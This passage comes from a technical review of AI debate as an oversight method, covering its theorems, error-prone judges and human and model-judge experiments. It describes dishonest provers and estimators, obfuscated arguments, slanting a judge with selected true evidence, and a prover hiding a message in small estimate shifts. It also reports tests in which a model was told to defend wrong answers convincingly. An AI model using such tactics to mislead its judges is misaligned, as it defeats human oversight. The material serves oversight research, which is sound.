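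A prover that secretly knew the factor could do better by picking the range that contains it, saying that 0.99 is too high and collecting 0.99. The theorem excludes this by letting the estimator use the prover's strategy as a subroutine, so the estimator can work out whatever the prover can. This assumption is plausible if both are copies of the same model. It is much less plausible if the prover is the stronger system, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

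Most questions aren't symmetrical enough for the estimator to find its probabilities so easily, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities always exist. They start from an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If the prover's strategy can detect a difference between the estimator's probabilities and the truth, on average over many questions, they shift the probabilities to reduce it. After a limited number of shifts, the prover can no longer detect any difference.

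The proof does not provide a practical way to build a good estimator. Its bound on the size of the estimator's strategy includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor alone is over a billion. Nobody can carry out the construction either, because each shift requires knowing the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find one.

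*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes what they call the first end-to-end attempt at such training. They used reading-comprehension questions about long passages, small language models (with one, three and eight billion parameters) as prover and estimator, and larger commercial models to decide the final claims. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and the prover hardly changed. The two larger models did no better, and in a sample debate the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't produce a signal that standard training can learn from, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their experiment can't establish this, because models that struggle to split a claim coherently never reach the point where the incentives matter. They acknowledge that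 the result doesn't refute the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

### What stability means

The same defence can defeat a true claim. Suppose that $N$ is prime and an honest prover offers the same 100 ranges. A dishonest estimator can answer as before, giving a probability of 0 that $N$ is prime and 0.99 for each range, and saying that exactly one of the range claims is false. Its first estimate is as wrong as possible, but its estimate for each range is off by only 0.01. The honest prover loses its whole first reward and can then recover only 0.01 times the value of the next round.

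Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition stable if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and these errors may be related in any way. The decomposition is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, so stable decompositions have a small $\rho$. In the example, each range is wrong with probability 0.01 and the conclusion with probability 1, so $\rho$ is 100.

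The stakes in the debate rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round. If the decomposition is $\rho$-stable, an honest prover gains at least as much when it finally exposes an error by the estimator as it lost earlier. Raising the stakes a hundredfold each round would handle the 100 ranges, but the reward for a correct answer at the start would be tiny compared with the later stakes. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds.

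Without stability, the procedure is no longer complete, so it may reject a true claim, even one that both systems know is true. It is still sound, since a false claim gets no easier to defend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness, not of safety. The prover needs only one stable decomposition, however many unstable ones exist. For a prime $N$, the prover could drop the ranges and rely on a primality test, which is short enough for the judge to repeat by computer.

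The first preprint, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem that Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected. Its definition limited the errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The July 2026 version instead limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. The dishonest estimator in the last example assumes that exactly one range contains a factor, so if the first 99 don't, the last one must. Its conditional probability that the last range has no factor is therefore 0 when the truth is 1, although its overall probability of 0.99 is nearly right. A definition that covers only estimators with small conditional errors would exclude this one.

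### Picking a subclaim at random

The three of them and Jonah Brown-Cohen also designed a simpler procedure without probability estimates, which they published in 2026 as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each, and these answers must together support the claim. The challenger then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the prover loses at once, or picks a subclaim for the next round. After the last round, the judge answers the one remaining question, and the prover wins if its answer matches the judge's.

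In their example, an AI system doing social science claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Both sides agree that it is justified if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the prover names 66 of them, or two-thirds, as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are incorrect or don't support the assumption. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are bad, has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a bad one, or slightly more than 1/4.

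If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false example overturns the majority. A challenger who checks one of the 50 at random has a 1/50 chance of finding it, and must check all 50 to be certain. The challenger should then take the first option and object that the argument is too sensitive. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | False examples needed to overturn it | Chance that one pick exposes a false claim | Fractional block sensitivity |
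|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is fractional block sensitivity, the measure the procedure uses to decide what counts as too sensitive. Imagine a saboteur who overturns the conclusion by changing some of the answers. The saboteur picks them at random, in a way that makes the highest chance of any one answer being changed as small as possible. If the smallest possible value is $1/\rho$, the fractional block sensitivity is $\rho$. With 66 supporting papers, the saboteur must change 17 each time, so the smallest possible value is 17/66 and $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 4. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims, changing one at random is enough, so $\rho$ is 100. This is the same $\rho$ as in the corrected definition of stability.

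To calculate it in general, call a set $B$ of answers a sensitive block if changing all of them together overturns the conclusion. Then

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

The challenger also uses the weights $t_i$, picking subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If the conclusion is false, the subclaims that the prover answers falsely form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1 and the challenger picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17.

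When the subclaims have subclaims, these chances multiply. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. The full tree, with 99 subclaims in every split, has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ questions at the bottom, but about 293 debates, each ending with one question for the judge, will expose a false claim with 99 per cent probability. If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest prover wins every debate. With 50 papers out of 99 at each level, the chance per debate falls to 1 in 125,000.

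Both procedures work for the same class of stable decompositions, but the newer one has a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question separately. The guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average, so a dishonest prover might still get a false answer accepted on a particular question. An average guarantee is good enough for training, where the aim is to reward honesty overall, but it is much less useful for settling a single dispute.

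The guarantees also differ in whether one side's strategy depends on the other's. The theorem for prover-estimator debate fixes the prover's strategy and then supplies an estimator suited to it, an arrangement that game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the estimator can keep up. In the newer procedure, each side has an honest strategy that works whatever the other does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this should make training more stable, but reports no experiments.

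### Why no procedure can do much better

The requirement of about $\rho^d$ debates is close to the lowest possible under the assumptions that all these theorems share. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves this for any checking method in which an honest challenger helps the judge and both can see the whole tree of subclaims. Suppose the two together ask $m$ of the questions at the bottom of the tree, and every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. Then some set of changes to the human answers overturns the conclusion but alters the method's chance of accepting it by at most $m/\rho^d$. This is because no method can check every answer with only $m$ questions, and a saboteur who knows which answers are likely to be checked can change others.

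A method that errs at most one per cent of the time therefore needs at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ questions. With a sensitivity of $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ levels, that is 63 questions. The count includes questions the challenger answers itself, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, which saves the human's time by having the debaters go through the entire argument.

Beating this bound requires dropping the assumption that human judgement is a black box, where the only way to learn how a person would answer a question is to ask them. Single-prover proofs such as Shamir's do without this assumption by using the code of the program they check, but according to the paper, it is implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. Weaker assumptions might be enough. In the low-degree oracles of Chen and colleagues, for example, the answers to some questions constrain the answers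 to others. Human judgements surely constrain one another to some extent, since a person who finds one contract clause clear will probably say the same about a nearly identical one. It is not obvious how to turn that into a theorem.

The challenger's own knowledge might also help. Barnes and Christiano distinguish arguments that follow the concepts a model actually uses from arguments that don't. The model would probably notice a mistake in the first kind, so if a challenger finds no flaw in such an argument, it is probably sound, however many steps it has. But it is difficult to convince the judge that an argument is of the first kind.

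### Which real arguments are stable?

Sensitivity multiplies across levels, so it can be low at each split but high overall. When a prover halves a computation, the sensitivity is only 2, because both halves must be correct. But a million-step computation takes 20 halvings, which raise the sensitivity to $2^{20}$, or about a million. A challenger who can't tell which half is wrong does no better than someone who checks steps at random.

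Long mathematical proofs fail for the same reason, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the optimistic possibility that every relevant problem either depends precisely on every step, as proofs do, or rests on noisy evidence, as much scientific knowledge does. Provers could then supply machine-checked proofs for the first kind of problem and use debate for the second.

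Many real arguments combine the two, which isn't necessarily a problem. Suppose a conclusion needs three premises, each supported by two-thirds of the relevant studies. The sensitivities are 3 and about 4, so a single debate exposes a false conclusion about one time in 12. An argument that needs 200 premises is much worse, however good the evidence for each. Software often has this form, because every function has to work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test. Such tests could support a claim that the program usually behaves as intended, but not that it has no exploitable bug.

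Scientists already do something similar when they combine studies, often repeating the analysis with each study left out in turn to see whether the conclusion holds. This would show that a majority of 50 papers out of 99 is weak. It would not distinguish a majority of 55 from one of 66, since neither depends on any single paper, although a false claim is more than twice as easy to catch with 66. Both procedures also take for granted that the agreed rule is good. If journals mostly publish papers that support the assumption, the majority may be wrong even though every paper in it is sound.

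Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement much as Chen and colleagues defend robustness, by arguing that human judgements are imprecise. This defence is persuasive when the argument being judged is the only reason to believe the conclusion. But Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write out an argument that supports the same confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. The expert may rely on concepts and experience that take hundreds of fragile steps to spell out. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions are like this. In such cases, a procedure that requires stability will reject conclusions that the expert has good reason to hold, and the judge won't be able to tell these mistakes from correct rejections of obfuscated arguments.

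## Theory: judges who make mistakes

In most theorems about debate, the judge can't be wrong about a small question, because the human-judgement oracle defines the right answer. That is reasonable for questions about what people think or want, but not for the conference organiser, who compares two session times and may misread one. An argument with a stable decomposition can tolerate a few such mistakes, but the organiser still has to decide how many checks to make and what to conclude when one fails.

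### Two ways to be wrong

Zhang and colleagues built a model in which the person makes mistakes. The person runs a series of small checks on a fixed claim, and two numbers describe each check. The first, $q$, is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, $c$, is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every bungled check counts as a pass, so a false claim passes with probability at most

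$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by $\bar q$ each time a check passes. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 per cent, they accept only when the score reaches 20. If any check fails, they reject the claim.

This rule works for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to beat a fair casino. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise sets it to zero, so the score doesn't rise on average. Because it starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even if the prover adapts its answers to everything said so far. The score is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

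Extra checks also make the person more likely to reject a true claim, because the claim has to pass every check and each one is another chance to see a fault that isn't there. The review therefore has to be long enough to limit false acceptances but short enough to limit false rejections. If the minimum length is longer than the maximum, no length is guaranteed to meet both limits under the model.

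Suppose the claim is that a design meets 1,000 requirements, and that if the claim is false, the design breaks at least 10 per cent of them. If the claim is false, each random check has at most a 0.9 probability of missing a violation, so the probability that 29 checks all miss is at most $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7 per cent. This bound stays just below 5 per cent if the judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of the violations they check. But if the judge also wrongly fails 1 per cent of the requirements that are met, a true claim passes all 29 checks with probability $0.99^{29}$, or about 75 per cent. If the judge makes both kinds of error only 0.1 per cent of the time, a true claim passes about 97 per cent of the time.

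The table shows how these figures change with the proportion of requirements that a false claim breaks. The last row covers a different kind of check, explained below.

| If the claim is false, one check exposes it with probability | Checks needed for a 5% limit, if the person makes no errors | True claim survives, 1% error rate | True claim survives, 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one requirement in 1,000) | 2,995 | almost never | 5% |
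| 1% | 299 | 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 29 | 75% | 97% |
| 50% (matrix check) | 5 | 95% | 99.5% |

The outcome depends on the ratio of two rates. If a check exposes a false claim with probability $\beta$ and the person wrongly fails a sound requirement with probability $e$, a true claim survives with probability roughly $0.05^{\,e/\beta}$. For this to reach 95 per cent, $e$ must be less than about a sixtieth of $\beta$. Someone looking for a single conflict among 1,000 requirements would have to make fewer than about one such error in 60,000 checks.

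Zhang and colleagues use the example of a ten-session conference with 100 requirements. If the organiser gets 90 per cent of the checks right and a faulty schedule may contain only one conflict, acceptance requires 332 passes in a row. If the organiser picks requirements at random for only a fifth of the checks and uses the rest to follow up the AI system's answers, the number rises to 1,663. The follow-up questions may well be more useful, but they add nothing to the guarantee because they have no guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict. Checking each requirement once would be quicker, but if all the organiser's errors were imaginary conflicts, a correct schedule would pass every check only about once in 38,000 attempts.

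The prover's mistakes can also cause a true claim to fail. If the prover cites the wrong record in 1 per cent of its replies, and the person errs on another 1 per cent, the true claim in the 29-check example passes only 56 per cent of the time.

### Better checks

A better check helps more than a longer review. Suppose an AI system says that the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) $A$ and $B$ is a third matrix, $C$. Checking random entries of $C$ would probably miss a single wrong one. In a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, the person instead picks a random column $t$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. This checks whether a random selection of the columns of $C$ adds up to the right totals. If an entry is wrong, then for any selection of the other columns, at least one of the two choices for its column, including it or leaving it out, exposes the error. Each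 check therefore catches a false claim with probability at least one half, and five independent checks catch it with probability at least 31/32.

The person could also multiply the matrices directly, a single check that catches every false claim if done correctly. Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods for matrices with 20 rows and 20 columns, given the same total effort. They set limits of 5 per cent for false acceptance and 10 per cent for false rejection. Five small checks stay within both limits, at 3.3 and 8.9 per cent. Direct multiplication slightly exceeds the false acceptance limit, at 6.2 per cent, because the person may make a mistake. But this result depends on a guess about how much harder the long calculation is. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, it stays comfortably within both limits.

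Another improvement is to re-examine any requirement that fails a check, since rejecting a claim after a single failure is harsh. In the example of 1,000 requirements, suppose the person errs 1 per cent of the time and rejects the claim only if a requirement fails on two separate looks. Thirty checks are then enough to keep false acceptances below 5 per cent, and the person accepts a true claim 99.7 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent.

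That calculation assumes the second look is independent of the first. Someone who misread a record through inattention will probably read it correctly the next time, but someone who confused two rooms with similar names may make the same mistake again.

### Errors with a pattern

Chen and colleagues suggest using repetition and majority votes to make a computation robust, but these methods remove random errors, not systematic ones. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. If most people misjudge a question in the same way, asking more people makes the wrong answer look more secure.

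UK AISI proposes a debate rule for the case where people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The challenger may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the human answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover wins exactly when it has an argument that holds up under every allowed replacement. A claim that passes doesn't depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions.

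The error rate $\varepsilon$ depends on which questions it is measured over. People might be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards the unusual ones that people get wrong, so nearly all the questions the judge sees might come from the other 1 per cent. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce avoids this problem, but the assumption that people are mostly right about those questions still needs evidence.

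A commenter on the proposal raised the opposite problem. If $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of all possible questions, the few relevant to one dispute may fall within that fraction, so the challenger could rewrite every relevant answer and defeat a true claim. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams working for longer. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly. The second method only checks that the system stays useful, so the value it gives may not be safe.

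### Simulations with a model as the judge

The guarantee Zhang and colleagues prove requires a value of $c$ that holds whatever the prover says, including accurate replies laid out so that the person is likely to misread them. An average success rate among volunteers wouldn't establish such a value, and nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out the proposed checks reliably.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model took the person's place as judge. They mostly used records from an earlier study by Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), reported in *Trust but Verify*. The prover chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and supported it with a few subclaims. The judge could accept, reject or challenge the weakest subclaim. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from which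 they used 513. The table gives the proportion of the prover's initial answers that the judge accepted without the prover ever changing them.

| Questions | Prover | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% |
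| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

On the science questions, the first two judges accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones, but rejected a third to a half of the right ones. On the harder test, Haiku's acceptance was no evidence that Sonnet was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

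In two further tests, they gave Sonnet the correct answers to the science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. In the first, Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false answers. In the second, they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. The theorem covers every way of lying, of which these tests tried only two.

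None of this measures how well people would judge. The judge model didn't tire or lose concentration as a person might. It also didn't follow the theorem's procedure. It made none of the prescribed checks, kept no score and could accept an answer without challenging it. Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees don't carry over to language models in these roles. Zhang and colleagues propose a study with human reviewers that would record each check, so that researchers could trace a wrong verdict to either missing evidence or a misreading of good evidence.

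### Learning from wrong verdicts

A wrong verdict in a single dispute does harm only once, but the harm can spread when developers use verdicts to train the debaters, because the debaters have nothing else to learn from. Lechner and colleagues studied how far it spreads when the debaters cooperate to find the right answers.

In a simple case based on their construction, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round and there are 40 possible arguments. Exactly one of them convinces the judge if the answer is yes, and none does if the answer is no. The debaters raise two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between guessing yes and no during those rounds, they make 10 mistakes and then know the answer.

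Now suppose the judge may fail to recognise the decisive argument the first five times it comes up. The debaters have to raise every argument six times before they can rule it out. That takes 120 rounds, and they make 60 mistakes, 50 more than if the judge were reliable. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any $d$ there are problems on which the best fixed strategy makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is reliable, but on which $k$ wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. They also give a strategy that makes at most $16dk$ mistakes on average, so the number need not grow faster than this.

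Ordinary online learning, in which the learner makes a guess and then sees the answer, is much more forgiving. If $k$ of the answers it sees are wrong, the best learner makes about

$$k + \text{a constant} \times \left(\sqrt{kd} + d\right)$$

mistakes, as Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) showed in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*. Here $d$ is the corresponding measure of how hard the problem is. With $d = 10$ and 1,000 wrong answers, the total is 1,000 plus a modest multiple of 110, while for debate it can be of the order of 10,000. Over a long run, the ordinary learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong answers, but the debaters' error rate may remain several times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts.

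The difference arises because a verdict depends on what the debaters say. The judge may say "no" because the claim is false, because nobody raised the right argument, or because the judge made a mistake. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, each debater has two possible arguments, and one of the four combinations misleads the judge. Debaters who choose at random get a correct verdict three times in four, and by following the majority of past verdicts they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge also gets a random third of the rounds wrong regardless of the arguments, the share of correct verdicts falls to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The verdicts are then as uninformative as coin tosses, and the debaters continue to be wrong half the time.

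The judge is reliable in Lechner and colleagues' case where cooperating debaters learn and competing ones don't. It always announces the true answer to one special question. The answer to every other question is no, but the proposer can defend it only by picking the right one of two arguments, and it can't know which is right. Against an opponent who refutes it whenever possible, the proposer loses half of these rounds whatever it does. In the worst case, it therefore already loses half of all rounds, and guessing at random on the special question doesn't make this worse. A proposer trained only to minimise its worst-case losses may go on guessing, and if the special question keeps coming up, it is wrong half the time. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it.

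This result is weaker than it sounds, because a competing proposer could also remember the first verdict without putting itself at a disadvantage. The example therefore shows a gap in the training objective rather than an inevitable effect of competition. Cooperation also assumes that both systems aim for the right answer. Irving and his coauthors proposed debate largely because developers can't take that for granted.

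### Correct verdicts and selected evidence

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* uses a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe to illustrate how true evidence can slant a judge's view. Suppose the bridge is unsafe, and several kinds of evidence would prove it. A debater who wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can choose the evidence that points to that cause. The verdict is correct, and every statement may be true. The rival is arguing that the bridge is safe, so it gains nothing by disputing why the bridge is unsafe.

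Some of this is unavoidable, because a correct answer can carry information that nobody asked for. The paper describes searching a list for any one marked item when three quarters of the marked items are in one half. An honest random search returns an item from that half three times out of four, so the result is a clue to which half has more of them. A searcher who favours one half can strengthen or weaken the clue and still return a correct item every time.

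The paper's main theorem concerns the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the prover estimates a probability at each step. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies in these estimates, since even an honest prover works from samples. A prover can use this tolerance to send one of two messages, shifting every estimate slightly up for one and slightly down for the other. In the least sensitive case the paper covers, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points barely affect the prover's chance of winning. The information they carry grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, much as a coin's slight bias becomes visible after enough tosses. At 0.04 points, the message would take millions of steps to become clear, so this channel matters only for very long arguments.

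The theorem measures how much the record reveals, not whether a person would notice it or be misled by it. Someone reading the evidence about the bridge could be influenced much sooner.

The proposed remedy lets the rival object to a persistent drift as well as to a single bad estimate. The judge averages the prover's deviations from human answers over a window of recent rounds. Averaging cancels most of the honest sampling error but leaves a constant shift in place, so a window of 100 rounds can reveal a shift ten times smaller than a single round can. An honest prover with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, and a prover whose shift is large enough for the window to detect wins with probability at most 1/150. But the judge must audit the whole window.

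The test detects only a steady drift in one direction. A prover that shifted its estimates up and down in a prearranged pattern would have an average deviation near zero. The test also would not help with the bridge if each piece of evidence were accurate, because there would be no deviation to average. The judge would need to know what the debater had left out, and neither side has an incentive to mention it.

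## Experiments with human judges

The theorems assume that people can answer small questions reliably. In 2020 William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, tested people on very small questions. They wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of one argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. In OpenAI's trials the year before, one judge had followed a whole debate.

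This method, called factored evaluation, caught some false claims because the arguments for them contained steps that looked implausible even in isolation. But participants often disagreed about which steps were valid, and the researchers considered the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps. If people wrongly reject one sound step in ten, for instance, they will accept a sound five-step argument only 59 per cent of the time.

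### Judges who had not read the story

To score a judge, researchers need questions that have known answers but that the judge can't answer alone. Reading comprehension is an easy source of such questions. The debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge, who hasn't read it, chooses between two answers to a hard question about it.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two such studies in 2022. People who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer, and judges who hadn't read the whole text saw both. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, although a comparison group in the first study benefited from seeing passages that people had picked out of the text. The second study added a round of counter-arguments, which made no difference. These debates were very short, so they are weak evidence about longer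 exchanges.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose, which the debating software confirmed were genuine. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) recalls hiring half of New York University's debate team for the experiment. The comparison condition, called consultancy, used a single expert, who defended the right answer half the time. Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies; guessing would have scored 50 per cent in either. Their confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after a debate than after a consultancy.

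Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges then picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. According to Michael, debate beat consultancy here too, and the judges were not overconfident.

### Debate as a way of delivering quotations

Most of these judges could probably have answered the questions themselves, given the story and enough time. The honest debater's main job was therefore to find and quote the decisive passage. A certified quotation is much like a certificate for a satisfiability problem, since finding the right 20 words among 6,000 takes effort, but reading them takes seconds. This may be why, in the first of the 2022 studies, selected passages helped judges but arguments did not.

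It also helps explain why consultancy did worse. A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, but in a debate the rival can quote that passage. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Hiding a text from a capable reader simulates a lack of information, but not a lack of expertise. In some real disputes the judge only lacks information, such as the one over the library version in the pull request, where the person just needs someone to point out the right record. In a dispute over a long mathematical proof, the judge can already see every line, and quoting line 400 doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether it follows from line 399.

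*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists other limits. On some questions, the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge, which would lead to a stalemate. The judges also began with no strong opinion about the answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether debate overcomes confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes.

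### Judges who already had an opinion

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as one about whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The language model GPT-4o played both debaters in the debates and the single consultant in the consultancies, and had reference sources to cite. The judges could ask questions during the exchange. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

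| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges, at 15 points, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made their judgements worse. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was just under five points, which could be due to chance. The published version, which adds claims about climate change, reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

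The consultancy score depends heavily on the rule that the consultant defends a falsehood about half the time. The detailed results imply that judges ended up with the right answer in 84 per cent of sessions with a truthful consultant, but in only 37 per cent of sessions with an untruthful one. If the consultant is right with probability $p$, the judges' expected accuracy is therefore about

$$0.37 + 0.47\,p.$$

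This exceeds debate's 70 per cent once $p$ is above about 0.7. On these figures, a judge would do better listening to one adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time than watching a debate. The calculation assumes that people would trust a more reliable adviser exactly as much as they trusted this one.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong, so lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

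In a second study, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o act as the judge, and gave it personas based on the human participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With a persona, it judged 78.5 per cent of claims correctly after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. Without one, it judged 69.8 per cent correctly, about the same as the human participants. After consultancies, the personas raised its rate of agreement with the participants' verdicts from 52 to 65 per cent. After debates, it agreed with them 66 per cent of the time with a persona and 68 per cent without. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5 and 70 per cent would agree about 61 per cent of the time even if their errors were independent.

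In Rahman's debates, GPT-4o had sources that the human judges hadn't read, so the debates could help by delivering evidence. The human trial in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used no hidden text. Its 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s concerned exploratory research rather than an existing market.

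Each participant in the basic debate condition read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent (38 of 92 people) to 57.6 per cent (53 of 92). In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51 to 49 per cent.

The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start well below 50 per cent, so guessing again would have improved its accuracy on average. The final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, because the groups were so small. Two other groups provide better evidence because they also judged a debate before discussing it with other people or with AI systems. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent, a real gain that still left about two people in five with the wrong answer.

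Discussion among the human judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63 per cent before it and 62 per cent after. Combining their separate verdicts worked better. The majority verdict in each group, weighted by confidence, was right 46 per cent of the time before the debate and 65 per cent after it. Judges were at least 85 per cent confident in only 28 per cent of their judgements, but three quarters of those were right. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

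### Deferring to a model that is usually right

In all these debates and consultancies, the researchers chose which answer each side would defend. In ordinary use, a person usually gets one model's best answer. Researchers call this open consultancy, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested it with models as judges. A person who accepts every answer the model gives can score well in open consultancy but will never catch a mistake.

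In an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, at least on questions that tested factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who sent none did best.

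Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers and the model gets 70 per cent of the others right. Together they score

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.82,$$

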